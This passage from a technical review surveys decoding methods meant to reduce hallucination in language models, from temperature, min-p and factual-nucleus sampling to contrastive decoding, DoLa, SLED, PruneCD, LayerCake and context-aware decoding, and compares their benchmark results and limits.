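*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) found that accuracy fell as temperature rose in every model it tested. Some small Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy, while larger models lost less. However, the experiment tested each model only on questions it had first answered correctly, so it couldn't show whether higher temperatures also corrected some wrong answers.

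Tests on complete question sets show much smaller effects. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four recent open-weight models on 1,094 factual questions at temperatures 0 and 1, with everything else the same. In all four, the share of questions for which the model recalled the complete answer changed by less than half a percentage point. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) also found most models stable over this range. The exception was Falcon-7B, an older and smaller model, whose factual alignment score on one dataset fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

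The best temperature for answering questions about supplied documents varies. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared four temperatures across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature 0 gave the highest accuracy in 60% of them, compared with about 25% expected by chance, so it probably has a real but small advantage. With 32,000 tokens of text, the typical accuracy gap between the best and worst temperatures was about 2 percentage points.

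A few models were more sensitive, including Llama 3.1 405B, which had a gap of 7.9 points. The study found that temperature 0 can increase fabrication in most models. It measures fabrication separately from overall accuracy, and the same setting can improve one and worsen the other.

### Fewer errors, more repetition

Probable text tends to be generic, so a rule that favours it may reduce errors by making the output less useful. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) measured this trade-off in base models with up to 530 billion parameters. The models continued opening sentences, and the researchers calculated the share of names and similar details in each continuation that didn't appear in the relevant Wikipedia article.

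In the largest model, switching from top-p sampling with $p = 0.9$ to greedy decoding lowered this error rate from 33.3% to 20.9% but raised the repetition rate from 0.1% to 15.9%. For example, after an opening sentence about lung cancer, the greedy continuation kept repeating the same estimate of new diagnoses.

Lee and colleagues proposed a compromise called *factual-nucleus sampling*. Their idea was that randomness does less harm at the start of a sentence than at the end. The words "Samuel Witwer's father is" don't commit the model to anything false, but continuing with "a Lutheran minister" does. They therefore made $p$ shrink as each sentence goes on:

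$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\; p\,\lambda^{t-1}\}.$$

Here $t$ is the token's position in the sentence, $\lambda$ sets how fast $p$ shrinks, and $\omega$ is the lowest value it can reach. With $p = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\omega = 0.3$, the value falls from 0.9 at the first token to about 0.59 at the fifth, and reaches 0.3 at the twelfth. It returns to 0.9 after each full stop.

The table shows results for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Diversity is the share of four-word sequences that are distinct across ten continuations of the same opening. Greedy decoding produces ten identical continuations, so its diversity can't exceed 0.1.

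| Rule | Errors in names and details | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, $p = 0.9$ | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, $\lambda = 0.9$, $\omega = 0.7$ | 46.2% | 0.78 | 1.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, $\lambda = 0.9$, $\omega = 0.3$ | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| Factual-nucleus, $\lambda = 0.5$, $\omega = 0.2$ | 39.3% | 0.38 | 16.1% |
| Greedy decoding | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |

The rule produces fewer errors than lowering $p$ throughout, at the same level of diversity. Fewer errors still come with more repetition, though, and the error measure is a proportion, so it doesn't show how much information the text contains.

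Many of the remaining errors can't be fixed by any sampling rule. With greedy decoding, the largest model gave Gayle Forman as the author of the novel behind the film *The Best of Me*. The model had ranked her name first, but the author is Nicholas Sparks, who writes similar books. Lee and colleagues reduced errors more by training the model further on Wikipedia, with a method designed to strengthen the links between facts. This cut the smaller model's error rate from 42.1% to 23.6% under the same sampling settings.

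### Loops in reasoning models

Repetition became less of a problem as instruction tuning improved and models grew larger, but it has returned in reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open-weight models on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same long sequence at least 20 times. Every reasoning model they tested looped at low temperatures.

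Smaller models looped more often, and so did models on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses with greedy decoding, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose reasoning it had learned to imitate, looped in 4%. The smaller model looped in 51% of its responses on the hardest problems, compared with 13% on the easiest.

Pipis and colleagues attribute part of this difference to how a small model learns. Suppose that in the training examples, a useful new step comes next 70% of the time and a restatement of a known fact 30% of the time. If the small model can't tell which of five possible steps is the useful one, it splits the 70% evenly, giving each step 14%. The restatement, at 30%, is then the most probable choice, so greedy decoding picks it each time the same choice comes up. As the repeated text builds up, the model also assigns a higher probability to further repetition.

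Other loops come from repeating a mistake. In one example, the model misapplied a rule for divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake.

A higher temperature breaks most loops, which is why the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B recommend one. Pipis and colleagues call this a stopgap, because the smaller models still write much longer reasoning than they need. A model stuck in a loop may never answer the question, as in the flaw repetition that Yao and colleagues observed.

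### Min-p and the dispute over its results

A higher temperature also makes poor tokens more likely, and top-p may not remove enough of them. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed a cut-off called *min-p* to address this. It keeps a token only if its probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most probable token's:

$$p_i \ge p_{\text{base}} \times p_{\max}.$$

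With $p_{\text{base}} = 0.1$, the cut-off is 0.09 when the top token has a probability of 0.9, and 0.01 when it has a probability of 0.1. The rule therefore allows more variety when no token is very likely.

One example in the min-p paper is a sentence about a rainbow that should end with "light". At temperature 1, the model gives that word a probability of 98.3%. Temperature 3 reduces it to 34.4%. Top-p raises it only to 38.2%. Min-p removes every option except "light" and "sunlight", which raises the probability of "light" to 80.9%.

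Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p improved reasoning and creative writing, and that human judges preferred it. These are their results for Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, on GSM8K.

| Temperature | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| 1.0 | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 6.2% |

Min-p clearly limits the damage from a high temperature. But both rules do best at the lowest temperature in the table, where top-p is slightly ahead, so someone who wants correct answers has little reason to use the higher temperatures where min-p does better. The results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, are even less informative. At temperature 3, min-p scored 24.6% and top-p 0.5%, but random guessing among the four options would score 25%.

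Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the evidence for min-p in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and found that the original account of the human study left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the total. They made twelve separate comparisons between min-p and the other samplers, and only one remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Nguyen and colleagues had pooled the conditions, including one with a poorly chosen top-p setting, into a single test.

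Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a much larger GSM8K experiment, with 31 temperatures and six cut-off values for each of top-k, top-p and min-p. When each rule was tuned equally, min-p generally did no better than the others. With a second prompt format, it outperformed them for 2 of 12 models. They accept that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures, where results are worse overall.

In the published version, Nguyen and colleagues defend comparing rules at fixed temperatures because people often choose a temperature first. That is reasonable for a writer who wants the variety of temperature 2, but it is more useful for someone trying to avoid errors to compare each rule at its best setting, where min-p has no clear advantage. Neither team measured hallucination directly.

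Newer rules are meant to make the cut-off depend less on chosen settings. *p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) removes the cut-off setting altogether, while *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues) aims to make the cut-off independent of temperature.

### Trying several continuations when the model is unsure

Another approach is to do more work only at uncertain points. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious Next Token Prediction*, start by calculating the entropy $H$ of the next-token distribution. If it is low, the system samples one token as usual. If it is high, the system writes several short continuations, each ending at the next punctuation mark, and keeps the one that the model finds least surprising. The number of continuations is

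$$N = \max\left(1,\ \min\left(10,\ \left\lfloor 10 \times \frac{H - 0.01}{1.5 - 0.01}\right\rfloor\right)\right).$$

The brackets around the fraction mean rounding down. In the earlier example, March, May and August had probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The formula uses natural logarithms, which give an entropy of 0.83, so the system would try five continuations.

Wang and colleagues measure surprise with *perplexity*, the exponential of the average $-\log p$ per token. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets. MATH is a set of competition problems, of which they used 200.

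| Method | GSM8K | MATH | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 79.8% (150) | 41.5% (290) | 72.9% (60) |
| Ordinary sampling | 79.4% (150) | 41.5% (290) | 72.0% (60) |
| Cautious prediction | 81.6% (460) | 47.1% (870) | 73.2% (350) |
| Beam search, 5 beams | 82.3% (740) | 48.0% (1,460) | 72.9% (310) |
| Vote among 40 answers | 84.8% (6,030) | 56.0% (11,700) | 76.2% (2,450) |

Cautious prediction makes a substantial gain on MATH, though this amounts to about eleven problems. It uses roughly three times as many tokens as greedy decoding on the two mathematics tests and nearly six times as many on StrategyQA, where it barely helps. Beam search does slightly better on the mathematics tests but takes more computation. The comparison also favors cautious prediction, because its temperature varies by test while ordinary sampling stays at 0.6.

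On TruthfulQA, the researchers used an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and measured informativeness as well as truthfulness.

| Method | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 79.1% | 78.5% | 57.6% |
| Ordinary sampling | 78.0% | 88.0% | 66.0% |
| Cautious prediction | 84.8% | 89.2% | 74.0% |

Greedy decoding was slightly more truthful than ordinary sampling but much less informative. Cautious prediction improved on both measures. This is the most direct evidence that a rule for picking tokens can reduce hallucination without making answers vaguer, although it comes from one model and one test of popular misconceptions.

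Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that their method is more likely than a single sample to produce a correct sequence. The proof rests mostly on the assumption that the correct continuation has the lowest perplexity whenever it is among the candidates. This assumption fails when a false answer has lower perplexity than the correct one, as with the second person's birth month.

In their own experiments, the least surprising text also wasn't always the best. When they generated complete GSM8K answers and kept the one with the lowest perplexity, accuracy fell from 79.2% with two candidates to 76.1% with forty. When they tried the same number of short continuations at every step, regardless of entropy, the TruthfulQA score dropped from 74.0% to 3.8% because the model tended to repeat itself.

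### Sampling by estimated correctness

In *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Li, Su and colleagues argue that token choice should often be less random when uncertainty is high. High entropy can mean that several continuations are good, as in a story, or that the model can't reliably predict what comes next. They think the second explanation is more common in reasoning problems with one correct answer, especially for small models.

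To estimate how often tokens are correct, the researchers ran models over reference solutions and checked how highly each model ranked the solution's next token. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave its first choice a probability above 80%, that choice matched the solution 90.7% of the time, and the second choice matched 3.9%. Larger models more often put nearly all the probability on one token, which may help explain why temperature affects them less.

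The researchers turned these estimates into three rules:

- *Greedy-Threshold* takes the top token whenever its probability is below 0.3, and samples normally otherwise.
- *Calibrated-TopK* groups steps by the model's confidence and keeps only the ranks that were correct at least 5% of the time in that group.
- *Calibrated-ε* predicts the correctness $\hat c$ of each token from its probability $p$, using $\log_{10} \hat c = A + B \log_{10} p$, and drops tokens with a predicted correctness below 5%. The reference solutions determine $A$ and $B$.

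If a model were perfectly calibrated, $A$ would be 0 and $B$ would be 1, and the third rule would drop every token with a probability below 5%. In practice, this fixed cut-off does nearly as well as the calibrated rules. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, answered each GSM8K problem 32 times at temperature 1 and took the most common answer. Accuracy was 38.6% with no restrictions, 40.6% with Greedy-Threshold, 46.7% with the fixed cut-off and 47.1% with either calibrated rule. Most of the benefit therefore came from removing improbable tokens rather than from the correctness estimates.

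Greedy-Threshold did better with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It raised the share of correct answers from 48.7% to 55.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 56.1% to 59.9% on the 2025 contest. When the final answer was chosen by a vote among 32 answers, there was no gain on the 2024 contest and a gain of 1.1 points on the 2025 one. The rule is simple, and the improvement is useful for someone who generates only one answer.

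The correctness estimates count any departure from the reference solution as wrong, even a valid alternative wording. A separate experiment by Li and colleagues supports the argument better. They used greedy decoding except at steps within one range of confidence, where they sampled freely. Sampling at the least confident steps did not improve majority-vote accuracy, while sampling at steps with a top probability of 0.3 to 0.6 improved it most.

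When the model is unsure, cautious prediction explores more and Greedy-Threshold explores less, but cautious prediction then keeps only the most probable continuation, which makes the two methods more alike. Neither is designed to make a model abstain. If a model gives each month a probability of about 8% for a birthday it has never seen, Greedy-Threshold still guesses whichever month is slightly more probable.

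The choice of decoding rule also affects how well the model's probabilities identify bad answers. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) tested this in *Decoding Uncertainty*, using a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking of outputs by quality. For one Llama model, probability-based scores averaged 23.6 with greedy decoding and 14.0 with beam search, so a rule that produces more probable text can make bad answers harder to identify.

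### Who can use these methods

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use all of these rules. Min-p is a standard option in Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM and SGLang, three widely used programs for running such models. Factual-nucleus sampling needs a small change to the code that sets $p$. The calibrated rules also need reference solutions, and cautious prediction needs the full probability distribution and a way to restart from a partial sentence.

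Customers of a commercial service can use only the controls that the provider offers. A temperature setting lets them try greedy decoding, but Greedy-Threshold and cautious prediction also need token probabilities, which providers increasingly withhold. Customers also can't intervene in hidden reasoning, because those steps never leave the company's servers. The available settings can differ even between models from the same company, so developers should check the current documentation for the model they plan to use.

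## Does subtracting a weaker prediction make the output more truthful?

Temperature, top-p and min-p work from a single list of probabilities, so they can do little when the model's most probable token is wrong. Contrastive methods add a second, weaker prediction of the same token, from either a smaller model or an earlier layer of the same model. They then prefer tokens that are much more probable in the strong prediction than in the weak one. This should make the output more truthful if popular wrong answers and stock phrases are probable in both predictions, while answers based on real knowledge are probable mainly in the stronger one.

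In their developers' own tests, these methods greatly improved scores on TruthfulQA and often helped with mathematics. Results on ordinary factual questions were much less consistent.

### The score and the cut-off

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, introduced the basic score. For each candidate token $x$,

$$\text{score}(x) = \log p_{\text{strong}}(x) - \log p_{\text{weak}}(x) \quad\text{if } p_{\text{strong}}(x) \ge \alpha \max_w p_{\text{strong}}(w),$$

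and every token that fails the condition gets a score of minus infinity. The condition is a plausibility cut-off, usually with $\alpha = 0.1$. It has the same form as min-p, which came two years later.

For example, Washington State's capital is Olympia, but Seattle is much better known. Suppose a model has to name the capital, with these invented probabilities:

| | Seattle | Olympia |
|---|---|---|
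| Strong prediction | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Weak prediction | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Strong divided by weak | 0.83 | 4 |
| Score (logarithm of the ratio) | −0.18 | 1.39 |

Greedy decoding would choose Seattle, but Olympia has the higher contrastive score because its probability is four times as high in the strong prediction as in the weak one. Applying softmax to the two scores gives Olympia a probability of 83%.

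The cut-off here is 0.05, a tenth of Seattle's probability of 0.5. Without it, a nonsense token could win because its probability is tiny in the stronger prediction but even smaller in the weaker one. In an example from Li and colleagues, the large model gave the fragment "NetMessage" a probability of about 3 in a billion, but the fragment got the highest score because the small model's probability was tens of thousands of times lower.

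The cut-off also helps when the next token is obvious. After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so subtraction left it with a score near zero and worse continuations scored higher. The cut-off removes those continuations because the large model gives them far less probability than "orn". Without the cut-off, a measure of similarity to human text fell from 0.92 to 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1.

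Later versions let the user set how strongly the weak prediction counts. With strength $\beta$, the new probability is proportional to

$$p_{\text{strong}}(x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{strong}}(x)}{p_{\text{weak}}(x)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ the subtraction has no effect. In the example, Olympia becomes more likely than Seattle once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.14, and its probability is 64% at $\beta = 0.5$.

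The subtraction gives the same result whichever answer is true. If Seattle were the capital, it would replace a right answer with a wrong one. The method helps only if the strong prediction differs from the weak one mostly because it reflects more knowledge, but larger models also learn more misconceptions. For example, TruthfulQA includes a question about what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest GPT-3 model answers that you get seven years' bad luck, and subtracting the smallest model's prediction could make that answer more likely.

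### A large model against a small one

Li and colleagues designed contrastive decoding to improve the quality of long texts, not their accuracy. They paired GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and OPT-13B with the smallest models in their families, GPT-2 small and OPT-125M. The models continued the openings of news stories, Wikipedia articles and fiction. On average, human judges preferred contrastive decoding for coherence 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling.

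Coherent text can still be false. One continuation stayed on its subject, a Sonic the Hedgehog game from 1991, while the version from nucleus sampling drifted into an email and then a discussion of music. But the coherent continuation also called the game a successor to *Sonic 3 & Knuckles*, which came out in 1994.

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the method on questions with definite answers. They used the first generation of Meta's Llama models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and subtracted the predictions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. With $\beta = 0.5$, GSM8K accuracy rose at every size:

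| Model | Greedy decoding | Contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| 13B | 17.4% | 22.7% |
| 30B | 35.3% | 43.1% |
| 65B | 51.0% | 56.8% |

Contrastive decoding also raised accuracy, from 68.0% to 74.0%, when the largest model's final answer was the most common one from 20 attempts. Running the small model added only about 3% to the computation, far less than generating more answers would.

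Contrastive decoding made factual recall slightly worse. The 65B model's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA and from 60.0% to 57.8% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. O'Brien and Lewis checked a sample of the TriviaQA answers marked wrong and found that about half were right, both with and without contrastive decoding. Their corrected accuracy estimates are 85.8% without it and 83.7% with it, a similar gap.

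One plausible reason is that the small model also predicts many well-known facts correctly. When both models give the correct answer a high probability, the subtraction gives it no advantage, and a less probable alternative can score higher if it passes the cut-off.

Contrastive decoding didn't improve arithmetic either. On standalone calculations such as multiplications, the 65B model's accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57.6%. In 100 GSM8K problems that the researchers checked by hand, arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8, while missing steps fell from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings from 24 to 21. These differences are too small to prove much on their own. In a larger comparison of 26,000 generated solutions, the model copied fewer words from the question when it used contrastive decoding, which suggests that the method makes it spend less of its answer restating the problem and more working on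 it.

This would also explain why the method gave no consistent benefit on GSM8K when the model answered without a chain of thought. On the harder MATH problems, it changed accuracy by little more than a point in either direction. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that those problems are too hard for the large model as well, so it has little extra skill for the contrast to bring out. Results on StrategyQA ranged from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 2.0.

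The choice of small model matters a great deal. Using a 7B model in the weaker role made the 65B model worse at GSM8K, presumably because the smaller model could already do some of the reasoning and the subtraction penalised that too. Weighting the contrast too heavily also reduced accuracy, which fell to 44.6% for the 65B model at $\beta = 1$.

### Late layers against early ones

A suitable small model isn't always available. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gets both predictions from one model. Like Sun and colleagues' detector, it converts the activity of an earlier layer into a provisional prediction. It then subtracts this prediction from the final one, using the same cut-off.

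The method is based on a pattern observed in the 32-layer LLaMA-7B. When the question was who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, and in which year, the predictions for easy words such as "was", and for words copied from the question, had settled by the middle layers, while those for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last few layers. If factual knowledge enters in the later layers, subtracting an early layer's prediction from the final one should strengthen that knowledge in the output.

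Because the change happens at different depths for different tokens, DoLa chooses the early layer afresh at each step. It measures how far each candidate layer's distribution $q_j$ is from the final distribution $q_N$, using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

$$\text{JSD}(q_N, q_j) = H\!\left(\tfrac{q_N + q_j}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(q_N) + H(q_j)\big).$$

Here $H$ is entropy. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. DoLa picks the layer with the largest divergence within one group of layers. The researchers divided the layers into two to four groups and used validation questions to choose a group for each task. They also added a penalty on repeated words, because DoLa tended to repeat sentences in long chains of thought.

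Chuang and colleagues compared DoLa with ordinary decoding and with contrastive decoding, using LLaMA-7B as the weaker model. These are their results for written answers on TruthfulQA:

| Model | Method | Truthful | Informative | Both | "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | Ordinary | 38.8% | 93.6% | 32.4% | 6.7% |
| | Contrastive decoding | 55.3% | 80.2% | 44.4% | 20.3% |
| | DoLa | 48.8% | 94.9% | 44.6% | 2.1% |
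| 33B | Ordinary | 62.5% | 69.0% | 31.7% | 38.1% |
| | Contrastive decoding | 81.5% | 45.0% | 36.7% | 62.7% |
| | DoLa | 56.4% | 92.4% | 49.1% | 8.2% |
| 65B | Ordinary | 50.2% | 84.5% | 34.8% | 19.1% |
| | Contrastive decoding | 75.0% | 57.9% | 43.4% | 44.6% |
| | DoLa | 54.3% | 94.7% | 49.2% | 4.8% |

Contrastive decoding has the highest truthfulness score at all three model sizes, but this is partly because the model often declined to answer. The prompt offered "I have no comment" as a reply, and the researchers suspect the larger models followed this instruction better than the 7B model did. If so, the subtraction would strengthen the larger models' tendency to decline as well as any extra knowledge they have.

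DoLa had the opposite effect. It raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 points across four model sizes, and much of the gain came from answering more questions. For the 33B model, truthfulness fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, so more of its answers were false. When asked about the effects of red shoes, this model originally gave no comment, but with DoLa it answered that they make it harder to hide, which the grader marked as false.

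Besides making the models answer more often, DoLa raised the share of attempted answers that were true. "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so calculating this share means removing those replies from both the truthful answers and the total. The share rises from about 39% to 53% for the 33B model, and by 13 or 14 points at every size. The set of attempted questions differs slightly between methods, but the consistent gain is encouraging. In one case, DoLa changed the model's answer for when the Declaration of Independence was signed from the familiar July 4, 1776 to the correct August 2.

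On StrategyQA, DoLa improved accuracy by 1 to 4 points. On GSM8K, the change ranged from a loss of 0.3 points for the 7B model to a gain of 2.8 for the 65B. In the same experiments, contrastive decoding lowered the 65B model's GSM8K accuracy from 51.2% to 44.0%, but it used a 7B model as the weaker model, a size O'Brien and Lewis also found harmful. Chuang and colleagues report that using smaller models instead raised contrastive decoding's accuracy, but not to DoLa's level.

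DoLa increased decoding time by only 1% to 8%. It didn't improve factual accuracy in a small GPT-2 model, and Chuang and colleagues suggest that the method needs a model large enough to store different knowledge in different layers. DoLa also can't correct a falsehood the model learned in training.

### Better ways to build the weaker prediction

Giving DoLa more layers to choose from often makes its results worse, which suggests that the most different layer isn't always the best one to subtract. *SLED* (2024) makes this criticism and avoids choosing a layer by comparing the final layer with all the earlier ones.

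SLED asks, for each plausible token $i$, whether the scores changed between an early layer and the last as they would if training had been pushing the model towards $i$. Let $\ell^{(n)}$ and $p^{(n)}$ be layer $n$'s logits and probabilities, let $N$ be the last layer, and let $e_i$ be the distribution that puts everything on token $i$. The evidence for $i$ from layer $n$ is

$$m_i^{(n)} = \max\!\left(\cos\!\big(\ell^{(N)} - \ell^{(n)},\; e_i - p^{(n)}\big),\, 0\right)^2,$$

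where the cosine is 1 if the two sets of changes point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. SLED combines the evidence from all the layers into a single estimate $m_i$, scaled so that the values sum to 1, and then adjusts the final logit (at temperature 1):

$$\tilde\ell_i = \ell_i + \alpha\,(m_i - p_i).$$

Here $\alpha$ controls the size of the adjustment. A token's score rises if the layers support the token more than its final probability reflects. The original logits stay in the calculation, so the method corrects the model's prediction rather than replacing it.

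Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers*, give the example of buying six toys at 10 tokens each, with 10% off for buying four or more. After writing "6 x 10", a model tends to write "=" because that usually comes next in such sums, and so it leaves out the discount. The predictions from many of the earlier layers favour another "x", which leads to 6 × 10 × 0.9 = 54.

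Despite this example, SLED's reported gains were much larger on TruthfulQA than on reasoning. For the base version of Llama 2 7B, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 24.0% to 52.9%. Across six Llama 2 models, StrategyQA and GSM8K accuracy never rose by more than 1 point. An August 2025 revision replaced the Llama results with multiple-choice tests on newer models. Rashtchian and Juan, who helped develop the method, report improvements of up to 16% on two datasets and a decoding time about 4% longer than DoLa's.

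*PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection to early layers, that their predictions may contain almost no information. On 1,000 TriviaQA prompts, the full Llama 3.1 8B model had an average entropy of 1.37, measured with natural logarithms, while the early layers that DoLa chose averaged 11.75. The maximum is about 11.76, which occurs when all of Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens are equally probable. On average, the early layer's 25 most probable tokens included fewer than one of the full model's top 25.

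Subtracting an even distribution lowers every score by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged, so the result is the same as greedy decoding. This is consistent with the same study's TriviaQA results, where DoLa's accuracy was 67.3% and greedy decoding's was 67.0%. DoLa still changed the TruthfulQA answers considerably, perhaps because the researchers tuned its settings separately for each test.

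PruneCD makes the weaker prediction by skipping a few of the model's middle layers. The researchers chose these layers by removing one at a time and finding which removals reduced multiple-choice accuracy the most on TruthfulQA validation questions. The weaker predictions had an entropy of 2.27 and shared an average of 15.5 of their top 25 tokens with the full model's. They were worse than the full model's predictions but still about the same question.

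With Llama 3.1 8B, PruneCD mostly improved how informative the answers were. Informativeness on TruthfulQA rose from 42.0% to 85.2%, while truthfulness rose from 88.9% to 92.8%. The 1B model also became much more informative, but its truthfulness fell from 73.4% to 66.5%. Mathematics scores improved by 3 to 5 points, and TriviaQA accuracy rose by about 1 point or less.

*LayerCake* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) weakens the model by hiding parts of the question from it. A transformer uses attention to draw on earlier tokens. In Llama 2 7B, the first five layers gave most of their attention to punctuation and the marker that opens the text, and the next twelve shifted towards words that carry meaning. LayerCake blocks attention to punctuation in the early layers to get one weakened prediction, and to meaningful words in the middle layers to get another. It contrasts the normal prediction with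 each and averages the results. When the researchers blocked both kinds of attention on a question about Japan's most popular sport, the model's answer changed from baseball to sumo, a tempting mistake of the kind the contrast should remove.

LayerCake reports the largest gain in factual recall of any of these methods. It raised Llama 2 7B's TriviaQA accuracy from 41.1% to 51.1%, while DoLa left it unchanged and SLED added about a point. The researchers chose where to block attention partly by analysing TruthfulQA, so the gains on that test, such as a rise from 34.2% to 37.7% on one multiple-choice measure, may slightly overstate the method's benefit. This doesn't explain the TriviaQA gain, but that comes from a single older model.

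*DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) fits a straight line to each token's logits from lower to higher layers and uses the trend to adjust the prediction, instead of choosing one layer to subtract. The paper reports improvements of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA, 8.1% on StrategyQA and 7.3% on GSM8K.

The table shows the change from ordinary decoding, in percentage points, that each method's proponents measured. Ranges cover all the model sizes they tested.

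| Method | Measured by | StrategyQA | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | O'Brien and Lewis | −1.1 to +2.0 | +3.6 to +7.8 | −2.3 |
| DoLa | Chuang and colleagues | +1.0 to +4.0 | −0.3 to +2.8 | not tested |
| SLED | *SLED* | 0 to +1.0 | +0.1 to +1.0 | not tested |
| PruneCD | Yu and colleagues | +1.1 to +2.9 | +3.2 to +4.6 | +0.5 to +1.1 |
| LayerCake | Wu and colleagues | +1.5 to +3.5 | not tested | +10.0 |

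The models and settings differ from row to row, so the table can't rank the methods, and several of the gains shrink in later tests. The table does show that TruthfulQA scores poorly predict results on the other benchmarks. A method can double the share of useful, truthful replies to questions about popular misconceptions while barely changing how often the model answers ordinary factual questions correctly.

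### With and without the source

A model can also make a faithfulness error by ignoring the document it was given. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with *context-aware decoding*, which uses the model's prediction with the document as the strong prediction and its prediction without the document as the weak one. Subtracting the weak prediction removes some of what the model would have output without the document.

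Suppose a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region, but the model tends to place it in the mountains of central Africa. The mountains have a probability of 0.5 with the passage and 0.6 without it, and the Great Lakes have 0.4 with it and 0.1 without it, the same figures as for Seattle and Olympia. Subtracting the prediction made without the passage favors the Great Lakes, because the passage made them four times as probable.

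Shi and colleagues tested the method on several model families, including OPT, Llama and FLAN-T5. In summarisation, it improved Llama's scores on measures of factual consistency by 14.3%. It was especially effective when the document contradicted what the model had learned in training. This is useful if the document is a current price list and the model was trained on an old one, but if the document is wrong, the method makes the model more likely to repeat the error.

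*Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (Yamaguchi, October 2026) applies the idea to a model's own reasoning. A model sometimes reasons its way to one answer and then gives another, apparently because the question alone suggests the second answer. Yamaguchi has the model write its reasoning first, then treats that reasoning as the document. The strong prediction of the answer uses the question and the reasoning, and the weak one uses only the question.

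To check whether answers now depended more on the reasoning, he swapped in reasoning written for a different question. With ordinary decoding, Qwen3-8B still answered 43.4% of GSM8K problems correctly, so its answers often didn't depend on the irrelevant text. With the contrast, accuracy fell to 27.8%. When the reasoning was correct, the contrast raised accuracy slightly, from 94.9% to 95.8%.

With the model's own reasoning, the contrast improved accuracy on all five benchmarks:

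| Benchmark | Ordinary decoding | With the contrast |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.2% | 89.9% |
| MATH | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.3% | 80.1% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 68.5% | 70.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 50.2% | 52.3% |

The large MATH gain starts from a baseline of 17.2%, which is very low for this model. The prompts told it to reason without stating the final answer and then answer briefly, which may have left some of the work undone. The other gains are about 1 or 2 points.

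An annotator in the study checked the reasoning behind all 1,319 GSM8K answers. The reasoning was correct in 1,201 cases, but without the contrast, the model got 33 of these answers wrong. The contrast fixed 10 of them and made none of the right answers wrong. In the other 118 cases the reasoning was wrong, and the contrast fixed none of the 110 wrong answers that followed.

The method therefore suits a case like the two-digit number problem, where the model chose an option that contradicted its own valid results. It doesn't help with the remainder problem, where the answer followed from bad arithmetic. Yamaguchi warns that relying more on the reasoning could also do harm when the reasoning is wrong. All eight answers that were right despite faulty reasoning stayed right in this test, but eight is a small number. The method adds just 1.5% to the total response time, because only the short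 final answer needs two predictions.

### Shifting the model's internal activity

Inference-time intervention has the same aim as DoLa but acts before the model computes its token probabilities. According to *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), the internal activity of many language models contains directions that correspond to recognisable properties, including one associated with factually correct statements. If so, pushing the activity in that direction while the model writes should make its answers more truthful.

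The method requires a set of questions with answers that people have labelled true or false. Each layer of the model contains attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens. The researchers use the labelled answers to find heads whose activity differs between true and false answers, and the direction of that difference. During generation, they shift the activity of those heads along that direction. This doesn't change the model's parameters or involve subtracting a weaker prediction. The original experiments used Llama and two models derived from it, Alpaca and Vicuna.

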